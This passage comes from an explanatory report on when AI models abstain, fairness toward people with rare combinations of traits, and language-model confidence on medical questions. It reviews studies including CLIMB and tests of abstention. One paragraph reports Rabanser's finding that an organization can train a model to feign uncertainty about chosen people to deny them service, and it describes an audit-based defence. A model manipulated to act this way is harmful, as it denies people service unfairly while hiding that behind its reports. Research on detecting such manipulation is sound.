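|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| LAION CLIP | 22.0 points | 4.0 points | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| SigLIP | 15.6 points | 6.2 points | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The answer-rate gap is the overall answer rate minus the lowest answer rate of any group. When the margin was used to decide when to abstain, the models tended to abstain on birds against the "wrong" background. To check whether the background was the cause, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type.

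When the researchers used simpler text descriptions, abstaining more often made LAION CLIP less accurate on the images it answered in its worst group. As the target answer rate fell from 90% to 70%, the error rate in that group rose from 73% to 79%, while the overall error rate fell from 37% to 35%. This matches the pattern Jones and colleagues described.

The top score did not work well on a second collection, with 60 kinds of object in six settings. It raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did little to even out answer rates. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a confidence score will make answer rates more equal, because noise is unrelated to group membership. For one model on the second collection, the top score did no better than noise. The researchers caution that their groups are image backgrounds, so the results do not show how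 evenly these models would answer different groups of people.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether a student will answer a maths question correctly. The threshold was meant to withhold 20% of predictions, and the models withheld 19% to 22% for each gender category. They withheld 15% to 18% for students in school years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for those in years 9 to 11, probably because older students get harder questions. Equalizing these rates would require a separate threshold for each group. That is feasible for a school year, but four patients are far too few to set a threshold for people with both A and B.

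### Why recalibration seldom helps

An ideal confidence score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. A model with 80% accuracy could then answer up to 80% of cases without error. In the two-group example, the model is 80% accurate for the minority and answers only 40% of their cases, yet 15% of those answers are wrong. Its error rate is therefore 15 percentage points above the ideal for the minority, compared with 2 for the majority.

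Rabanser and Papernot trace such shortfalls to five sources:

- chance in the outcome itself
- a model too simple to capture the real pattern
- confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order
- too little data for setting the threshold and measuring accuracy
- imperfect training, or new cases that differ from the training data

In medicine, chance alone accounts for a large shortfall.

Many recalibration methods raise or lower confidence scores without changing their order, so at a given answer rate, the same people get answers as before. In image tests, a standard correction made the stated probabilities more accurate but barely reduced the shortfall. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced it more, because this changed the order of the scores.

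Multicalibration can also change how patients rank by confidence, because it corrects one group at a time. With enough patients who have both A and B for a reliable correction, it could raise their predicted fall risk from 19% to 40%. The model's confidence that they won't fall would then drop from 81% to 60%, so a 75% cut-off would send them to a doctor.

The shortfall also grew when test images differed from the training data, as when a cancer detector was given images from a different hospital system. The models made more confident mistakes on these images, so their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

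*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstention improves performance in every group if the model satisfies sufficiency, which means roughly that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Even then, the model may answer much less often for some groups than for others.

### Abstaining only when both answers are ruled out

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) proposes answering people in small cells and abstaining only where there is strong evidence against every possible answer. The method gives everyone in a cell the same yes-or-no prediction. It first treats every possible rate of the outcome as equally likely, then updates those likelihoods using the cell's records. Finally, it checks whether, in a new sample of the same size, everyone or no one could plausibly have the outcome.

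If three of six people had the outcome, both results are plausible, so the method chooses a prediction that fits the evidence from broader groups. If 51 of 100 had it, neither result is plausible, and the method abstains. It abstained for 50.4% of people in a data set on income, 9.6% in one on reoffending and 11.3% in one on bank marketing.

O'Neill and Costello argue that this is fairer than a confidence threshold, which abstains most often on small groups. But it would give odd results for the hospital stays in the original invented table. Among the 9,604 patients with neither condition, 10% had a stay, and among those with exactly one condition, 20% did. Each rate rules out both "all" and "none", so the method would abstain for these 9,996 patients. It would give a prediction only to the four with both A and B, because two stays among four people are compatible with either answer. A 10%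 risk is useful information for the other patients, but the method can't give it as an answer.

The method's reported accuracy is also weak evidence that it works for new people. On the reoffending data, it was right for 77.6% of the people it made a prediction for, compared with 67% to 69% for three other methods. However, O'Neill and Costello tested it on the same records and outcomes it had used to make its predictions. Those 5,388 people were spread over 1,485 cells, fewer than four per cell on average, so the method could partly fit chance differences between cells.

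### Is it unfair to abstain on rare cases?

The case against abstaining can be put as an argument in five steps:

1. Members of minorities are more likely to have combinations of traits that are rare in the data.
2. Models are less confident about rare combinations, so a confidence threshold withholds more answers from minorities.
3. People without an answer are worse off than people with one.
4. A rule that leaves a group worse off is unfair unless it prevents enough mistakes and no milder rule would do.
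5. Abstention often fails that test, because the human who takes over may do no better and a warning would be milder.

There is some evidence for the first step. In the income data, O'Neill and Costello found that 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

The second step depends on the model. An additive model would produce an answer for the patient with A and B, so the danger for that patient is a confident answer that may be wrong, rather than no answer.

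*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) supports the third step with the example of loan applications. If a lender's model abstains, the applicant may wait longer and depend on one loan officer's judgment, while a similar applicant from a better-documented group gets a faster and more consistent decision.

One reply is that a wrong answer can be worse than none. Suppose a patient is told that the risk of a fall is 19%, but the medicines for A and B interact and the true risk is twice that. The patient may keep taking both medicines. A patient who gets no figure and goes to a pharmacist may learn the true risk and change medicines.

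This reply assumes that the person who takes over is more accurate than the model. In the two-group example, 23% of the answers withheld from the minority (140 of 600) would have been wrong, so referring these people to human reviewers reduces mistakes only if the reviewers are wrong less often. If the reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, total errors in minority cases would fall from 200 to 120, but at 30% they would rise to 240.

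The Stanford AI Lab's summary assumes that abstaining is easy in medicine because a doctor can make the diagnosis instead. A doctor may never have met a patient with both A and B, but can examine the patient, order tests and ask a pharmacist. Someone predicting whether a borrower will default has fewer ways to find out more. Sargeant and colleagues cite a study by Angelova and colleagues in which most judges who overrode an algorithm when setting bail did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already advantaged, although a few did better than the algorithm. Sargeant and colleagues mistakenly describe the judges as lenders. The study is only indirect evidence about abstention, since the judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation before overriding it.

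Organizations can also abuse abstention. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) shows that an organization can train a model to appear uncertain about chosen people, and so deny them service, while the model's accuracy stays high. His proposed defence combines cryptographic checks with an audit to find people for whom the model is right more often than its confidence implies.

People with a rare combination of traits would be hard to protect this way. Suppose an insurer lowered its model's confidence to 55% for everyone with both A and B so that the model would decline to answer them. Even if the model's predictions for all four patients were right, the audit would have little evidence of tampering, because the model would get all four right 9% of the time if 55% were its true accuracy.

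### Withholding an answer or showing it with a warning

The last two steps of the fairness argument resemble a test in British law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A rare combination of traits is not itself a protected characteristic, so a claimant would have to show that the rule disadvantages a group the law protects.

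Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions is harder to justify than showing them with a yellow warning flag. The flag keeps everyone in the same process and preserves information that could help a reviewer decide. They leave open whether the flag leads to better decisions.

In the two-group example, whether to withhold the model's answers depends on how reviewers respond to seeing them with a warning. Suppose reviewers working alone would misjudge 30% of the 600 minority members whose cases the model refers, making 180 errors. If they saw the model's answers with a warning, they might correct half of the 140 wrong ones and mistakenly overturn a tenth of the 460 right ones, leaving 116 errors. If the warning led them to overturn a third of the right answers, there would be about 223 errors, and withholding the answers would have been better.

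Reviewers can also react too little to warnings. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a reoffending score called COMPAS at sentencing, but required five written warnings to accompany the score. Sargeant and colleagues cite criticism that such warnings do little, because judges have limited ability to evaluate the tool and the score influences them anyway. Warnings also lose their effect when they appear too often.

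Lenders and colleagues propose withholding some answers and explaining why. Their system looks for groups, including combinations such as Black women, for whom the model predicts bad outcomes unusually often. It then compares each affected person with similar people from a favoured group. When a prediction looks unfair, the system passes the case to a reviewer and explains the concern if the model is confident, and reverses the prediction without review if it is not. The system keeps only patterns that are frequent enough and statistically significant, so it would be unlikely to find one that affects only four people.

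For the patient with A and B, what triggers a flag or an abstention matters more than which of the two the model uses. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which depends only on the predicted probability and is highest at 50%. Like the 75% cut-off, it does not account for how rare a combination is. A 19% risk has an entropy of 0.70 bits, so with a cut-off of 0.8 bits, the patient would get the 19% estimate without a warning.

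## Whether language models notice unusual combinations

A developer with a table of patients can count how many of them match a new patient. A language model has no such table, so people have to judge from its confidence or from what it writes whether it has detected an unusual combination.

### Four ways to read confidence

Token probabilities come straight from the model's output. Before producing each token, the model gives every possible token a score. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher takes the scores ℓ for the option letters and converts them into probabilities:

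pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If the scores for four options are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first option gets 81%.

Agreement between samples works even when a company hides the token probabilities. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and checks how far the answers match. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, collected ten answers to each question, shuffled the four options every time, and calculated:

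confidence = 1 − H / log 4

Here H is the entropy of the ten answers, which is zero if they all agree and log 4 if they are spread evenly over the four options. If eight answers pick one option and two pick another, confidence is 64%. For free-text answers, the researcher first groups those that mean the same thing.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage, but its answer can differ widely from its token probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026) gave models medical questions with the correct option removed. LLaMA-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities averaged 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split over four options. For GPT-4o, the two figures were 86% and 88%.

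A probe uses the numbers a model calculates internally on the way to an answer. Researchers record these numbers for many questions with known answers, then train a small classifier on them to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

None of these methods measures how many similar people the model learned from. Suppose a language model follows the log-odds formula for the patient with conditions A and B and puts the risk of a serious fall at 19%. Its confidence in "no fall" is then 81%, whether the training text described four patients with both conditions or 4,000. Ten sampled answers would probably agree, and the stated percentage would probably be similar. A probe could do better if the model's internal activity differs for unfamiliar pairs, but a probe trained to separate right answers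 from wrong ones may not detect that difference. The corrections that Fedorova and colleagues fitted can bring confidence closer to accuracy within a group of questions, but they don't count similar people in the training data.

### Rare facts and rare combinations

Language models are more accurate and more confident about facts that appear often in their training text. Each appearance raises the probability of the correct next token, so after thousands of appearances that token gets nearly all of the probability. For an obscure person's birthday, the probability is spread over many dates, and repeated answers tend to disagree. Low token probabilities and disagreement between samples therefore give some warning that the model's answer is unreliable.

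A rare combination of familiar traits is a different problem:

| | Rare single fact | Rare combination |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An obscure person's birthday | Risk of a fall with both A and B |
| Relevant training text | One mention, or none | A great deal about A and about B |
| Ten sampled answers | Probably many different dates | Probably similar estimates |
| Accuracy | Usually wrong | Often right, unless A and B interact |

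If the model combines what it has learned about A and about B in the same way every time, its ten answers will agree, even if the two medicines interfere with each other and the true risk is 40%. Poor results on obscure facts therefore don't show that a model will do badly on rare combinations, and a confidence signal that works for obscure facts may fail for combinations.

Frequency is also harder to define for a combination. A pair such as nitrates and sildenafil can be rare among patients but often written about. Two diseases can also appear together in thousands of lists that don't mention how they affect each other. The number of documents that mention both parts of a combination is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model could have learned about it.

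### Patients with one to four conditions

In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find every condition in a patient who may have several. They generated 1,600 fictional patients. For half, they combined ePOCT+, a set of decision rules for diagnosing sick children, with statistics from 36,779 records. For the other half, they used DDXPlus, a public collection of synthetic patient records covering 49 conditions. Each half had 200 patients with one condition, 200 with two, 200 with three and 200 with four.

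The software drew a patient's first condition in proportion to how common it was. It then drew each further condition, d, using these weights:

weight of d = P(d) × ℓ(d, d₁) × ℓ(d, d₂) × …

P(d) is how common the condition is, d₁, d₂ and so on are the conditions already drawn, and ℓ is the lift, which is above 1 when two conditions occur together more often than chance predicts. A condition that affects 10% of patients and has a lift of 1 gets a weight of 0.10. One that affects 2% and has a lift of 4 gets 0.08, so the software picks it almost as often. The lifts for ePOCT+ came from the children's records. Each DDXPlus record has only one condition, so the researchers asked a language model to estimate the lifts.

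Next, the software merged the findings for the chosen conditions into one record and added one or two unrelated complaints. It discarded any patient with contradictory findings or with a condition that had no finding of its own.

Six models played the doctor: GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma-4. Each could ask up to 20 questions before choosing conditions from a list, and was told that the patient might have more than one condition. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played the patient throughout. In a separate test, the models received the full record at once.

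The table shows how often they named exactly the right set of conditions, from the worst model to the best:

| Conditions | DDXPlus, interview | DDXPlus, full record | ePOCT+, interview | ePOCT+, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% to 27% | 9% to 76% | 13% to 22% | 14% to 39% |
| 2 | 0% to 9% | 4% to 23% | 5% to 8% | 20% to 30% |
| 3 | 0% to 1% | 1% to 8% | 2% to 7% | 10% to 16% |
| 4 | Under 1% | 0% to 2% | 0% to 4% | 4% to 11% |

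Averaged over all four rows, no model found the exact set in more than 10% of interviews from either source. The models did poorly even on patients with one condition, mainly because they added conditions the patient didn't have. On DDXPlus, they returned about two diagnoses per patient in this group.

Some of the decline from one condition to four occurs because a model has more conditions to find. A model that independently finds each condition 70% of the time will find all four only 24% of the time. But the share of true conditions found in DDXPlus interviews also fell, from 70% for patients with one condition to 32% for patients with four. When models had the full record, the share fell from 89% to 55%. Telling the models how many conditions to look for did not prevent the decline.

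The records did contain enough information. Kesmen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on about 80,000 other patients from the DDXPlus generator. Given the full record, it identified the exact set of conditions for 99.5% of patients with one condition and 79% of those with four. Training on patients generated in the same way gave it an advantage, so the comparison shows only that the task was possible.

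CLIMB tests whether models can handle several conditions at once, but not whether they can handle rare combinations. It draws conditions by prevalence and lift, so combinations that are common in its source statistics appear most often. The 200 ePOCT+ patients with two conditions had only 92 different pairs, and the software almost entirely excluded pairs that never occurred in the children's records.

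CLIMB also leaves out most of what makes an interaction between diseases dangerous. When the software merges two DDXPlus conditions, it keeps every yes-or-no finding from both, and the higher severity rating when both have one. The merged case therefore never includes a new finding that neither disease would cause alone. The main test also did not measure the models' confidence, so it can't show whether they were less sure about patients with unusual pairs of conditions.

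All six models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Kesmen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reasoning models lose as much accuracy as other models over long conversations, but they did not test this on CLIMB. The CLIMB results may not apply to newer models, or to the same models with more time to reason.

### How the second condition gets lost

Anchoring means holding on to the first explanation that fits. To test for it, Kesmen and colleagues created 195 patients who each had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, once starting with three findings from one condition and once with three from the other. Everything else about the patient stayed the same.

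GPT-5.6 named the condition behind the opening findings in 65% of interviews, the other condition in 32%, and both in only 17%. Gemma-4 showed a weaker form of the same pattern, naming the first condition in 58%, the other in 41%, and both in 24%.

In a second experiment with 97 patients, the opening included two symptoms that either belonged only to the first condition or were common to both. GPT-5.6 named the second condition 37% of the time when the symptoms belonged only to the first, and 51% of the time when they were shared. The share of responses naming both conditions rose only from 27% to 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In many of the additional responses that named the second condition, GPT-5.6 named it instead of the first.

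A model can miss a condition because it asks the wrong questions or because it misreads the answers. To separate these causes, the researchers used seven respiratory illnesses and paired each patient who had two of them with a patient who had only one, with the same opening complaint. They then varied the source of the findings and the method of diagnosis. The logistic regression in this table is a new one, trained on these illnesses, and each percentage is the share of 168 patients with exactly the right diagnosis:

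| Source of the findings | Method of diagnosis | One illness | Two illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | GPT-5.6 | 36% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6's questions | Logistic regression | 74% | 46% |
| A decision tree's questions | GPT-5.6 | 47% | 23% |
| Full record | GPT-5.6 | 42% | 26% |
| Full record | Logistic regression | 86% | 79% |

For patients with two illnesses, better questions raised GPT-5.6's score from 17% to 23%, and the full record raised it to 26%. Keeping its original questions and replacing only the diagnosis step raised the score to 46%. So GPT-5.6 lost more by misreading the findings than by failing to collect them, although its questions were weaker too. The decision tree asked between seven and ten questions on average, while GPT-5.6 nearly always used all 20.

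Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. In the DDXPlus interviews, GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven questions. When the researchers made it continue to 20, its working list for patients with four conditions included an average of only 1.9 of them, and most of the conditions it added were wrong.

One possible explanation is that the models count evidence for one diagnosis as evidence against the other. Kesmen and colleagues show mathematically that this would produce anchoring, but they note that the shared-symptom experiment can't confirm this explanation.

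Anchoring matters for rare combinations because a model can't warn about a pair of conditions if it has found only one of them. If the patient with A and B starts by describing symptoms of A, a chatbot may never identify B. The problem is smaller when both diagnoses are in the record, as in the invented table.

### Confidence when something is missing

Several studies in 2026 changed medical questions to see whether models would become less confident or abstain. Tahermazandarani and colleagues used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In their first experiment, they added increasingly strong warnings, up to one that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-5's accuracy went from 83% with no warning to 84% with the strongest one, and its stated confidence went from 81% to 80%.

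The researchers describe this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. That criticism is too harsh for GPT-5, which was correct to keep the same confidence because the warnings removed no facts and the questions were still answerable. It is fairer for Mistral-7B, which was right only half the time but always stated a confidence of at least 97%.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing it as abstention:

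| Model | Abstained | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | almost 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 16% | 97% | 83% |

A model choosing at random among the four options would abstain 25% of the time, so three of the models abstained less often than chance. GPT-5 abstained in only 19% of cases, but it made the fewest confident mistakes, and its average confidence was 12 points lower than on the original questions, a change that the abstention rate alone doesn't show.

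Nothing was missing from the patient's description, despite the wording of the new option. A doctor who knew the right answer would say it was not on the list, rather than that there wasn't enough information.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed facts from about 2,000 questions, half from a public collection based on medical licensing exams and half from AMBOSS, a private question bank. GPT-4.1-mini identified the fact in each question whose loss would most hinder a correct answer and rewrote the question without it. Each question had four versions, with or without that fact and with or without an option to abstain.

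Removing the fact made some models measurably less certain. On AMBOSS, the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 fell from 55% to 45%, and the average size of its conformal sets with a 90% guarantee rose from 3.3 options to 3.9. But when phi-4 could abstain, it did so on only 4% of the altered questions, compared with 1% of the unaltered ones. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 45% of the altered questions, but also on 37% of the unaltered ones.

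Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain raises uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. Part of that increase arises because uncertainty is measured by the size of the conformal set, which the extra option can itself join. In one test, GPT-4.1-nano's sets grew by exactly one option on average, from 5.71 to 6.71. The paper lists an abstention rate of 0% for every GPT model on AMBOSS, even in versions with no option to abstain, so those zeros may not be real measurements.

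Human annotators reviewed 49 altered questions and judged that a doctor should decline to answer 38 of them. The Qwen models under review abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11 (18%). There is no sign in these few cases that the models abstained more often when they should have.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from a small pilot. Nazzal wrote 45 descriptions of patients with memory problems that pointed, strongly or weakly, to either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. Some left out useful facts, and others included conflicting evidence. GPT-4.1-nano received each description in three wordings (135 trials) and had to choose one of the two explanations and state its confidence.

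The model was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about 5 percentage points when facts were missing. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time, although that figure is based on only seven wrong answers.

Conflicting evidence had almost no effect on the model's confidence. When patients showed both moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline and signs of depression, the model was right in 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. It had no option to answer that a patient had both conditions. The trials covered only three patients, each described in three wordings, so they are weak evidence of a general fault, but they are the part of the study closest to testing a combination of traits.

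Results for other models were mixed. Confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1-nano, but much worse for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes in the 108 trials, so its confidence on right and wrong answers could not be compared.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Warnings that information might be missing had little effect on models' confidence, while removing facts made them somewhat less certain. Even then, this uncertainty seldom led them to abstain.

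None of this establishes how a model would handle the patient who has both A and B. That patient's record is complete, listing both conditions and both medicines, but there is little evidence from other people with the same pair. A model that responds well to gaps in a record may not respond at all to a shortage of similar cases.

### Markers of sexual orientation and religion

Another kind of test adds a trait to a complete record. Testoni and Calixto took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams and inserted a sentence such as "The patient is Catholic" shortly before the end. The sentence gave the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both, and was not meant to change the correct answer. They tested nine models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.1, and measured confidence by how much ten answers agreed.

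Describing the patient as homosexual lowered accuracy in all nine models, by 0.3 to 7.2 percentage points. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 1.4 points, from 89.2%. Describing the patient as heterosexual usually had a smaller effect, ranging from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.7 points. Religious markers mostly caused small losses.

Confidence often fell too, but not always by the same amount as accuracy. When the patient was described as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points and its confidence by only 0.1. A rule that refers uncertain cases to a doctor would miss most of those extra mistakes.

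The effect persisted when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and asked for answers in free text. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points with the homosexual marker and by 0.6 with the heterosexual one. In one case, it replaced a correct explanation of kidney failure, based on liver disease, with one involving HIV, and its confidence stayed high even though nothing in the description supported the change.

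Testoni and Calixto conclude that combining orientation with religion often does more harm than the sum of the separate effects. Their own figures for accuracy do not support this as a general rule. With nine models and three religious labels (Catholic, Muslim and atheist), there are 27 combinations that include the homosexual marker. The loss was larger than the sum in only 8 of them:

| Model and markers | Homosexual alone | Religious label alone | Sum | Both together |
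|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, Catholic | −2.4 | −1.1 | −3.5 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, atheist | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, Muslim | −7.2 | −2.1 | −9.3 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.1, Catholic | −1.4 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

In 12 of the 27 cases, adding a religious label to the homosexual marker made the loss smaller. The sums tend to be too large, perhaps partly because any extra sentence distracts a model a little, and adding the two separate effects counts that distraction twice.

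The confidence figures are more directly relevant to joint rarity. Fewer patients are both homosexual and Muslim than are homosexual, so if models were less confident about rarer patients, they should be least confident with both markers. In 19 of the 27 combinations, the models were more confident with both markers than with the homosexual marker alone. This is evidence against a simple link between rarity and confidence. A good model would have ignored the markers, which were irrelevant to the medical questions, so the result doesn't show a fault in the models.

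### An experiment that would isolate rarity

None of these studies varied how often two traits occur together while keeping the frequency of each trait fixed. CLIMB varied the number of conditions, the abstention studies changed the questions or the options, and the study of social markers inserted traits without measuring how often they appear together in text. A direct test needs to compare pairs of conditions that often appear together with pairs that rarely do, using conditions that are equally common individually.

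Researchers could start with a language model whose training text is public and count the documents that mention each condition. They might choose conditions that each appear in about 100,000 documents, then pair some that appear together in 5,000 documents and others that appear together in only five. Half the pairs in each group would have a known interaction. For a fair test, the interaction should follow from facts about each treatment, such as one medicine blocking the enzyme that clears the other from the body. The model could then work out the right answer even if no document described the pair.

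This gives four groups, with a different ideal reply for each:

| | No interaction | Known interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Common pair | Correct estimate, no special warning | Correct estimate that includes the interaction |
| Rare pair | Correct estimate, with a note that direct evidence is scarce | The interaction, or lower confidence and a warning that names the pair |

The researchers would first ask about each condition separately to confirm that the model can answer correctly about each one. They would then ask the same question about every pair and score whether the answer is right, the model's confidence as measured by each available method, and whether the reply mentions the combination as a source of uncertainty.

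Comparing confidence across the four groups would help show what it depends on. If confidence depends only on how familiar each condition is, it will be about the same in all four groups. If it depends on how often the two conditions appear together, it will be lower for rare pairs, whether or not the conditions interact. If it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong, it will fall mainly where accuracy falls.

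Warnings about common pairs would count as false alarms. A model that warns about the combination for 60% of rare pairs and 60% of common ones has not detected rarity, even if each warning looks sensible by itself.

The test would need about 560 pairs, 140 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that interactions reduce accuracy more when a pair is rare. This assumes that accuracy is 60% for rare pairs with an interaction and 80% in the other three groups.

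Real conditions can never be matched perfectly, because some pairs are rare in text for medical reasons. Doctors may avoid prescribing the two treatments together, or one disease may affect children and the other the elderly. A second version of the experiment could avoid this problem by training copies of an open model on text about invented diseases. The researchers would choose at random which pairs often appear together, mention each disease the same number of times, and swap the common and rare pairs in another copy. If swapping the pairs changed the model's confidence, the cause would be how often each pair appeared in the training text.

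## Generic advice and specific warnings

Advice is generic if it would be the same without the person's particular combination of traits. One test is to remove the combination from the question and see whether the answer changes. Comparing a patient who has conditions A and B with a patient who has neither isn't enough, because a reply can address each condition separately without considering what happens when someone has both.

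A stricter test compares the replies to four patients: one with neither condition, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. If the reply to the patient with both contains nothing beyond the replies to the patients with only A and only B, it is generic about the combination, even if it suits each condition well. This test applies an additive baseline to advice instead of risks.

Language models word their answers differently each time, so a tester should ask each question several times and have reviewers compare the content without knowing which patient each answer was for. The tester should also swap B for an unrelated condition, to catch stock phrases such as "having both conditions can complicate your care". Suppose 9 of 10 replies to the patient with A and B recommend checking the two medicines together. If only 1 of 10 replies does so after the swap, the advice is probably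 specific to that pair, since chance would produce a difference this large only about 0.1% of the time. If 8 of 10 still do, it is a stock phrase.

Generic advice can be correct. If traits A and B don't affect each other, the right advice for someone with both may be the advice for A plus the advice for B. A reply can also change for a bad reason, so passing the test doesn't make it good.

### Four replies to the patient with A and B

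Suppose the patient tells a chatbot about both conditions and their medicines, and asks how likely a serious fall is this year. As before, a model that adds log-odds puts the risk at 19%, but both medicines lower blood pressure and the true risk is 40%. Here are four possible replies:

| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Generic advice with a blanket disclaimer | "Keep active, clear away loose rugs and have your eyes checked. This is not medical advice." |
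| Refusal | "I can't estimate that for you. Please see a doctor." |
| Advice tailored by stereotype | "With both A and B you must be quite frail, so stay at home when you can and let your family do the shopping." |
| Specific warning | "Your risk is about 19% if the effects of A and B simply combine. It could be much higher, because both of your medicines lower blood pressure, and only four of the 10,000 patients behind that figure had both conditions. Before changing anything, ask a pharmacist this week whether the two are safe together." |

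The generic reply may contain good tips, but a patient with neither condition would get the same ones. The disclaimer adds only that the chatbot could be wrong, which is true of every answer it gives. This patient could follow the tip to clear away the rugs and still keep taking both medicines.

The refusal would pass the test if the chatbot gives estimates to people with only one of the conditions, because that would show it is responding to the combination. But the patient can't tell whether the chatbot refused because of the combination or because it never discusses falls, and won't know what to ask the doctor. As with any withheld answer, the result depends on who handles the question next.

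The stereotyped reply also passes, because it would change if the patient didn't have A and B. But the change comes from a guess about what people with A and B are like. The patient never mentioned being frail, and staying at home could weaken the legs and make a fall more likely.

Only the specific warning identifies the combination, the uncertainty it creates, and who can resolve that uncertainty for the patient. If the medicines turn out to be safe together, the patient will have made an extra visit to a pharmacist. A chatbot without access to the table would have to leave out the figure of four patients. Quoting the effective sample size instead would hide how few patients had both conditions.

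### Five guidelines for one woman

When a person has several conditions, advice that is right for each one can be wrong for that person. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) worked through the classic example, an imaginary 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They combined the recommendations from the leading guideline for each condition, choosing cheap and simple options where possible.

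The resulting plan has 12 medicines in 19 doses, spread over five times of day, at a cost of $406 a month. It also has 14 other tasks, such as diet and foot checks. The most expensive medicine, omeprazole, is there to protect her stomach from another one, naproxen. Some of the recommendations work against each other:

| Recommendation | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Naproxen for osteoarthritis | Raises blood pressure, weakens her diuretic, and increases the risk of bleeding from the aspirin in her diabetes plan |
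| Hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, for high blood pressure | Raises blood sugar (probably only slightly) and may weaken her diabetes drug glyburide |
| Weight-bearing exercise for osteoporosis | The diabetes guideline warns some patients with advanced nerve damage to avoid it |

Each recommendation responds to one of her diagnoses, so a tester who removed that diagnosis would not find the recommendation generic. But the plan is generic about her combination of diagnoses, because it is five separate plans added together. A chatbot that looks up a guideline for each condition and merges the results would produce much the same plan.

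The example has limits, since Boyd and colleagues did not follow real patients, and they point out that doctors adjust guidelines to suit the person. All five conditions are also common, so doctors have had many more chances to learn which treatments clash than they have had with a rare combination.

Guideline writers have found this hard to fix. Boyd and colleagues expected that guidelines for combinations of diseases would be unwieldy and have little evidence behind them. *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice* later reviewed 16 guidelines and found that 15 had specific recommendations for patients with one additional condition, but only one had them for patients with more than two. In *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, an international working group on the problem reviews its first ten years and reports that several guidelines now cover multimorbidity, but that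 the thousands of possible disease combinations are still a major difficulty.

### Software that finds conflicts between guidelines

Checking pairs of recommendations is easier than writing a guideline for every combination. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, built a system that does this automatically:

1. Language models extract each drug recommendation and rewrite it as a rule, "if condition C, then action A".
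2. A logic program takes two rules and checks whether one patient could meet both conditions.
3. If so, the program checks whether one rule allows a drug that the other prohibits.

They applied it to 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that treat diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. After an expert had corrected the extracted rules, the program found these conflicts:

| Type of conflict | When it occurs | Pairs of rules |
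|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Both rules apply to exactly the same patients | 37 |
| Implication | One rule's patients are a subset of the other's | 115 |
| Local | The two groups of patients only overlap | 2,442 |

In one local conflict, a rule recommends the drug for people with diabetes and moderate kidney disease, while another prohibits it for people with symptoms of low blood pressure. The rules conflict only when both apply to the same patient. Local conflicts make up 94% of the total in this table, although the paper's text gives the share as 90.6%.

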